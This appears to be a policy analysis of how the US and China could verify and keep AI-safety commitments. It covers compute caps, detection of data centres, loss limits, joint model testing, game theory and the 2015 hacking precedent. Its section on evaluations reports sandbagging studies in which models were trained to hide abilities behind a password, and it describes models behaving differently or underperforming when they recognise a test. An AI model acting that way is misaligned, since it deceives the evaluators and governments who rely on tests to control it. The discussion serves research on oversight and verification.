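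Using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence takes much less preparation. Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but an engineer on a secret Chinese government project would still be taking a far greater risk than an employee who reports an American company. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a large secret project might have to recruit from a group that intelligence agencies could watch.

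Each side can use intelligence to check compliance without the other's permission. Cold War arms control treaties also forbade each party to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of checking. However, an agency that learns of a violation may be unable to prove it without revealing its source, and the accused government can deny it.

A ban on AI that improves AI would depend heavily on these human sources, because early research leaves few physical traces. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, using around 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in less than four days, and no known method could find every such set of chips in the world. Some ideas work only at a larger scale,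 and tests of those would be easier to notice.

Automation would also weaken the human sources, because a secret project would need fewer people who might talk if AI systems did most of the research. Scher sees one advantage for inspectors, which is that constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring a scientist.

### Why a compute cap gets harder to check

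Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continued, the number of chips needed for the same ability would fall quickly:

| Time since the cap took effect | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
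| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

A fixed cap of 10²⁶ would therefore allow much more capable models each year. To hold capability steady, the governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres with the capacity of about 10,000 H100s or more. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. On the figures above, the forbidden run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about eight months.

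A cheating developer could get below the threshold at an even earlier date by using fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips instead of 32,000, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days. The developer might also divide the work among several small sites, though coordinating them would be difficult.

The 10,000-chip line is uncertain. It rests on one study, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that a state trying hard to conceal a data centre might hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as a possible location and notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether others could detect a data centre there.

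The sixfold figure is also an estimate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods save far more computing in large training runs than in small ones, so a small secret project might gain less than sixfold in a year. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post, suggests a much faster rate for developers who are catching up, which would reduce the number of chips needed from 32,000 to about 540 after one year. But a commenter objects that the estimate includes models whose developers used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look unusually efficient.

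A threshold based on training compute already appears to miss some frontier models. In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. These models include some that advanced the frontier. AI safety laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model, 机器之心 reports. Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run.

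backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that it depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. "Most" Claude models could leave out Mythos and Fable, the ones that alarmed governments. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could cut this to a third. Training an equivalent model would then still need about 32,000 chips for 90 days, enough for a satellite to notice. This is a reasonable objection, but at a sixfold annual gain it buys less than a year.

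Anthropic has asked American lawmakers to lower their threshold to 10²⁵ operations. A training run of that size needs only about 3,200 chips for 90 days. This threshold may work inside one country, where the government can demand a company's records. A foreign government would find it much harder to detect such a run from outside, so it would need inspectors or hardware records at an earlier stage. The two countries could reduce the problem by tracking every new chip from the factory, since a tracked chip does not become harder to find when algorithms improve. Chips hidden before the agreement would remain a danger.

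### Limits based on the finished model

Some developers would prefer to measure the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using "pretraining loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Developers would agree on a minimum loss and not go below it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years.

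Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's openness but sees problems with a limit based on loss alone. Such a limit ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). A limit between the two losses would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss.

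In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think developers could game a loss limit, though they would accept one alongside other measures. Companies would first have to agree on how to calculate loss. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's, which distorts a simple comparison of their losses.

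Comparing American and Chinese models would be harder still. OpenAI measured its models' loss on private code they had not been trained on. It would not want to give that code to a Chinese competitor, and any developer that received it could train on it and spoil the test. The two countries would need a new set of texts that both trusted and that their developers could not train on.

Joint evaluations would test compliance with a red line more directly, because they measure what a finished model can do. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心. However, the two governments have no agreed procedure for joint tests.

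Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to cheat than a loss limit, because a company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it had. This argument works well for commercial models, but a secret government model has no customers, so lowering its score would not hurt sales.

A developer can underestimate a model by testing it badly, or could deliberately train it to fail the tests. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that they could get models to do poorly on questions about dangerous subjects while doing well on ordinary ones. They also trained models to hide an ability until the user entered a password, so an inspector who did not know the password would underestimate the model.

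A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as models improve. Of four Claude models that Anthropic compared, Fable 5.2 misbehaved least but was also the most aware of being tested, so its better behaviour may partly reflect that awareness. A model could similarly underperform on purpose in a test of ability if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

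Repeating the test would not solve this problem. If a model fails a dangerous task 100 times out of 100, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3%, but only if the model used its full ability in those attempts. Although a high score proves that a model has an ability, a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring it out.

Testers can sometimes recover a hidden ability with a little extra training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) found that a few good examples of the task were often enough. Extra training requires the model's weights or a service that lets outsiders modify it. American testers can therefore do this with China's open-weight models, but Chinese testers cannot do it with a closed American model unless its developer agrees. If a red line relied on such tests, China's compliance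 would be much easier to check than America's.

The two governments could combine the methods to partly offset the weaknesses of each. If a developer declared a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the resulting model performed like one trained with a tenth of that, inspectors would have reason to test it again with more effort. If a model were far more capable than its declared training could explain, they would have reason to look for undeclared chips.

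## Would either government make such a commitment and keep it?

Either government would probably keep a promise that protects its own people whatever the other side does, such as testing whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. A promise to slow AI development is much less likely. Each government would have to believe that the other was slowing down too, and neither has an agency that could clearly enforce the promise at home. The closest precedent is Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's 2015 promise about hacking. Detected Chinese break-ins at American companies fell around that time, but analysts disagree about why, and American officials later accused China of breaking the promise.

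### When restraint pays

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, can show what a government would need to believe before it held back. In the table, each country either restrains its frontier AI or races to develop it, and a higher number is better for that country. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | China restrains | China races |
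|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains** | 3 each | 0 for the US, 2 or 4 for China |
| **The US races** | 2 or 4 for the US, 0 for China | 1 each |

Much depends on what a country gains by racing while the other holds back. Suppose this is worth 2 to it, while mutual restraint is worth 3, mutual racing is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth nothing. If the chance that the other side will hold back is p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, so with these values a government should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

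Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each side likes mutual restraint best but fears being the only one to show it. Talks could help just by making each government more confident that the other will show restraint too.

If the payoff from racing alone is 4, the average payoff from racing becomes 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than the average payoff from restraint. In this game, the better-known prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does not help, because a government would race even if it were certain that the other side would hold back.

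Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose each side has a probability q of catching the other cheating, and responds by racing too, which leaves the cheater with 1 instead of 4. Cheating on a country that keeps its word then yields 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, on average, while honest restraint still yields 3. Cheating stops being the better choice once q reaches one third, so verification could work even if inspectors missed most violations.

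But a one-third chance of catching a cheat is the minimum, and it is enough only for a government that is certain the other side will show restraint. Better checks reduce the trust a government needs. If each side would catch the other cheating half the time, and would then get 1 instead of 0 because it could start racing again, restraint is the better choice when the other side is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Cheating also has to be caught before the race is over. The largest data centres can finish a big training run in days, so a discovery made months later might come too late.

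People who think the winner of the race could lose control of what it has built should put the payoff from racing alone nearer 2, while those who expect AI to bring a decisive economic or military advantage, and think the dangers are manageable, should put it nearer 4. Trump sounded like the second group in September 2026 when he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also say AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together".

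One government with the wrong beliefs is enough to prevent restraint. If Washington thinks racing alone is worth 4, it will race. Beijing should then race too, even if it would have preferred mutual restraint, because holding back alone would leave it with nothing.

The payoffs also depend on what the countries promise. A country that tests whether its models can help someone make biological weapons is safer even if its rival does no testing, so the payoff for restraint alone might be 1.5 instead of 0. If the payoff for racing alone is 2, that country should test its models whatever the other does.

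The model treats each country as a single player, which leaves out the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both slowed their companies' AI development without any promise from China. They evidently thought some restraint was worthwhile by itself. But ABC News also reports Amodei's warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". This suggests that restraint becomes riskier the longer one side keeps it up alone.

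### What Washington wants

The Trump administration mainly wants to keep the American lead in AI. Even Bessent, who runs the talks for Washington, said in his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", The Straits Times reported.

Trump's remarks on guardrails have changed from month to month. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Department of Justice). Roytburg notes that Bessent had proposed an alert system to the Chinese that week, so the administration's private diplomacy didn't match its public position.

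By 8 November Trump had told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he told leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The next day he said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs.

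These remarks are more consistent than they look. Trump objects to rules that would slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on, and a joint guardrail that both sides respected would not do that. But he was wrong to tell CBS that China had no such restrictions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University replied in Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026) that China has built a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with special rules for humanlike AI and for agents. Few of these rules are known to limit what a frontier model can do, so Trump has a point about capabilities. Still, if he thinks China regulates nothing, he will underestimate the chance that it would restrain itself.

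American domestic politics could both encourage and hinder a commitment. Xiao points out that Trump's softer remarks to CBS came just after the midterm elections, when many Americans opposed new data centres and wanted stronger AI regulation. She said it was unclear whether the federal government would take concrete measures. Trump did say he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

Business Standard reported that China hawks in Congress, emboldened by allegations of Chinese espionage linked to Nvidia, renewed their push for stricter export controls in November. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations a smear. The hawks' campaign makes it riskier for any president to sign an agreement that looks like a concession.

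Opinion on the talks does not follow party lines. After the May summit, Semafor asked three senators about them. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration because he wanted "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner". A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so its supporters would have to win over many senators who share Blumenthal's doubts.

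### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government wants people to keep control of AI, which favours a deal with Washington. But it also wants to catch up with the United States and to have an equal say in the rules, and those aims could easily get in the way of a deal.

Xi has repeated the phrase "under human control" since September. Roytburg observes that it closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before he used it at the White House, and that it let Beijing present itself as the responsible power. The concern may still be sincere. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers were warning about. But *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the government has also dismissed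 some such warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

The strongest official language so far appeared on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing adds that no country can handle such risks alone.

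Matt Sheehan of Carnegie considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest yet in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. But jacquesthibs points out that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also take the key phrase to mean an "intelligence burst", a looser idea.

Whatever its status, the essay is not an offer to limit frontier AI, and Qing does not call for slower development. In a passage plainly aimed at Washington, Qing says that repeated export controls and exclusive clubs created by "certain countries" are seriously eroding the trust needed for work on military AI and joint risk assessments. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on these subjects could build trust, but it would fall far short of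 a rule about which models a company may release.

Other writing in the party press shows why Beijing might prefer to race. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a party magazine article, Yang Jianlei (2026) says China still depends on others for high-end training chips and has long been better at following than at inventing. He calls moving from "following" to "leading" a key problem for the country to solve. He also describes AI as a tool of production, and panic about machines replacing people as a confusion to clear up. Yang and Qing wrote only five months apart, so the party press allows both views.

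Chinese companies seem closer to Yang's view. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies now take the prospect of human-level AI seriously, but not yet the prospect of AI that far surpasses people. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A ban on AI that improves AI without human direction could stop that plan, depending on how much engineers supervised the training.

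Equal standing matters to Beijing partly because the country that defines a risk can influence how it is handled. An article from Tsinghua CISS argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models casts American technology companies as "both sources of danger and essential partners in control", and that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of AI risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. None of the major Western democracies joined. If Beijing accepted a commitment drafted by Washington alone, it would undercut what it has been telling these countries.

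### The case against talking

Sceptics worry that the weaker side will use talks to buy time. If Chinese models are nine months behind, and the United States pauses for six months while China secretly carries on, the gap shrinks to three months. China worries that a pause both sides kept would preserve the American lead, so either government could suspect that a proposed pause is a trick.

This is a serious objection to a pause, but a weak one to the talks held so far. Neither government has delayed anything because of them, and Washington tightened its chip rules only three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The risk would become real if American officials put off a safety rule or an export control in the hope of a deal.

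A second worry is spying. Blumenthal expects talks to involve the theft of intellectual property, and China's record gives him some support. China Books Review notes that in November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Anthropic's models to run a largely autonomous espionage campaign.

Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, thinks the United States would learn more from dialogue than it would lose. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as saying that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going", and as asking whether they wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That may persuade an American sceptic, but a Chinese official could cite it as a reason not to take part.

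Both sides will use the talks to try to learn about each other, and careful preparation can limit what they reveal. The Chinese have more to hide about how their government makes decisions, and the Americans have more to hide about their models, because their best ones are closed and China's best are often free to download.

Sceptics also expect China to demand chips in return for cooperation. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. But the United States loses nothing by refusing a request, and China agreed to the talks without any known concession on chips. The danger of such a demand is greater in talks about stricter promises.

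China Books Review raises a different objection, that credible talks about control will not be possible until Beijing has models as capable as America's. It compares China to the Soviet Union, which had to acquire nuclear weapons before anyone negotiated over them. But the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Both sides needed enough weapons to fear each other, but they did not need equal numbers. By that standard, China's models may already be close enough to America's for credible talks.

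### Who could carry out a promise?

A leader can make a promise quickly, but to keep it, officials have to test models, give orders to companies and restrain their own intelligence services. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand frontier models are usually not the people with power over them.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
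| Test frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); nuclear laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes, with no clear leader |
| Stop a release | No general power; the Commerce Department can use export controls | Cyberspace Administration, through registration of AI services |
| Restrain or detect hacking | National Security Agency (NSA) and civilian cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
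| Limit military AI | Defense Department | People's Liberation Army |
| Negotiate | Treasury | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with the commerce and foreign ministries |

CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, but it cannot order companies to do anything. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. American officials would need CAISI's help to explain to Beijing how Washington tests models, and CAISI may not be free to provide it.

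Trump set up the current American system on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Officials use a secret process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may voluntarily give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out a licensing system. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, while CAISI's parent body is only consulted.

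It is unclear whether the order requires anyone to test a model. Asia Society describes it as the first American framework for the classified evaluation of frontier models, focused on cyberattacks. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, and that it gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond working out which models it covers. Both accounts may be right if the agencies evaluate models without written orders to do so. But China could hardly rely on a promise when Americans interpret its legal basis so differently.

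A voluntary system has a more basic weakness. If Washington promised that every new frontier model would be tested for its ability to help with biological weapons, a single company could break the promise by refusing. The government can pressure a company, as Anthropic found when it had to withdraw Fable 5 in June. But export controls restrict foreigners' access to a model, and do not give officials a general power to stop an American company from training a model or using it at home. Trump or the next president could also cancel the executive order at any time.

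For a promise about military AI, the Defense Department would matter far more than the Treasury. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum that called for an update within 90 days to the department's directive on autonomous weapons. If he and Xi did agree that people should always be involved in military decisions, that directive would be an obvious place to write it down. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so the companies' own rules would be a poor substitute for a rule in the directive.

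China has more compulsory rules than the United States, but it is no clearer which agency would be responsible for a commitment on frontier AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires security assessments from developers of large language models and must register their services before the public can use them. Officials could in principle add a test for extreme risks to this process. But they built it mainly to control online services and content, and a company that posts a model's weights abroad may not be offering a service in China, so the process might not apply to it.

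Many other ministries have a stake in AI, including those responsible for industry, science, economic planning and state security, but none both specialises in frontier risks and has authority over the others. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners might expect to be CAISI's equivalent, is a network of institutes that does no testing of its own, so American testers have no obvious counterpart in Beijing.

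Beijing has a written basis for common rules. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers biological, chemical and nuclear misuse as well as loss of control, and has a system for grading risks. Thorbecke writes that the government has since released a framework warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. These standards, which are still only planned, could make a Chinese promise easier to enforce than a voluntary American one, but only if they limit dangerous abilities.

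Xi may have less power to enforce a commitment than people usually assume. He could probably stop a well-known company from releasing a particular model, but it would be harder to make ministries with competing aims enforce a technical limit for years, especially when some of them have the job of helping Chinese companies catch up. Asia Society also warns that the commerce and foreign ministries cannot align the military, security and industrial agencies, so China's negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most.

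### What it means that the Treasury leads

Putting Bessent in charge gives the American side a negotiator whom the president trusts, which CAISI or the State Department could not offer. Bessent also runs the trade talks with He Lifeng, so he has other concessions to offer. In the Chinese commentary *从技术变革到全球治理*, Zhou Li (2026) calls him the central force behind American AI policy, but also describes deep conflicts inside the US government over who should control the technology. Beijing may therefore see Bessent as the person most able to deliver on a commitment.

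The arrangement also has drawbacks. The Treasury has not traditionally dealt with AI, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. The Treasury will naturally see the risks to banks more clearly than the risks from a pathogen or a runaway agent. If the dialogue depends on Bessent's relationships with Trump and He, it could also end when he leaves office, as the Geneva channel did after the change of administration in 2025.

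The Treasury administers American financial sanctions, which are especially useful for making another country keep its word. They can cut a foreign company off from banks and customers around the world. The threat of sanctions seems to have played a large part the last time an American president persuaded Xi to promise restraint in a field where cheating was easy.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

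By 2014, American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. The US government accepted that countries spy on each other for national security, but it objected to theft that helped Chinese companies compete. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and a trade union, and Beijing responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues.

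Obama increased the pressure in April 2015 by authorizing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their work. At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's first state visit to Washington, the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing to impose these sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi did not want sanctions to overshadow the trip. In early September he sent Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's police and security services, to Washington for several days of talks.

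On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to regular meetings of senior officials and a hotline. This was a political commitment, with no inspectors and no agreed penalty.

The evidence on what happened next comes mostly from security companies that investigate break-ins. CrowdStrike, an American company, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into a customer's network the day after the announcement, and that their targets included several technology and drug companies. But *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 study by its competitor FireEye, found that successful break-ins by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests had fallen by about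 90% in two years.

American officials later decided that China had broken the promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that Chinese hacking had dropped after 2015 but was by then "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with stealing data from dozens of technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

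Analysts disagree about how much the promise achieved, partly because FireEye saw the decline begin in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the announcement. The criminal charges against the five officers could explain the early decline, but so could Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption, which made it harder for military hackers to earn money on the side. The drop was steepest in the summer of 2015, as the two governments approached a deal. This is consistent with the promise having had a real effect, but the threat of sanctions could explain it equally well.

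They also disagree about what the numbers measure. FireEye could count only the break-ins that somebody detected. Some of the work seems to have passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful, so part of the fall may be due to better hiding. The wording of the promise also makes violations hard to prove, because it prohibits theft for a particular purpose. An investigator can show that someone copied the plans for a jet engine, but cannot easily show whether the thief meant them for the air force or for a manufacturer.

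China most likely reduced its most conspicuous commercial hacking for two or three years because exposure and the threat of sanctions had lowered its payoff from cheating, as described in the payoff table. After the promise, the United States held back the sanctions it had prepared. Relations then worsened once the trade war began in 2018, and stealing became attractive again. The promise is less likely to have changed what the Chinese government thought it was entitled to do.

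A promise about frontier AI would in some ways be harder to enforce than one about hacking. Victims of hacking have good reason to investigate it and can hire companies to do so, whereas a secret training run has no victim who might notice it. China Books Review calls for Washington to link deeper engagement on AI to measurable changes in China's cyber behaviour, but the experience of 2015 suggests that the two sides would also argue about the measurements.

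The choice of negotiator may matter as much as the wording. Meng could take the American demands back to security agencies he oversaw. He Lifeng's portfolio is finance and trade, so someone else in Beijing will have to give the orders if the next promise concerns secret training runs, stolen model weights or military AI.
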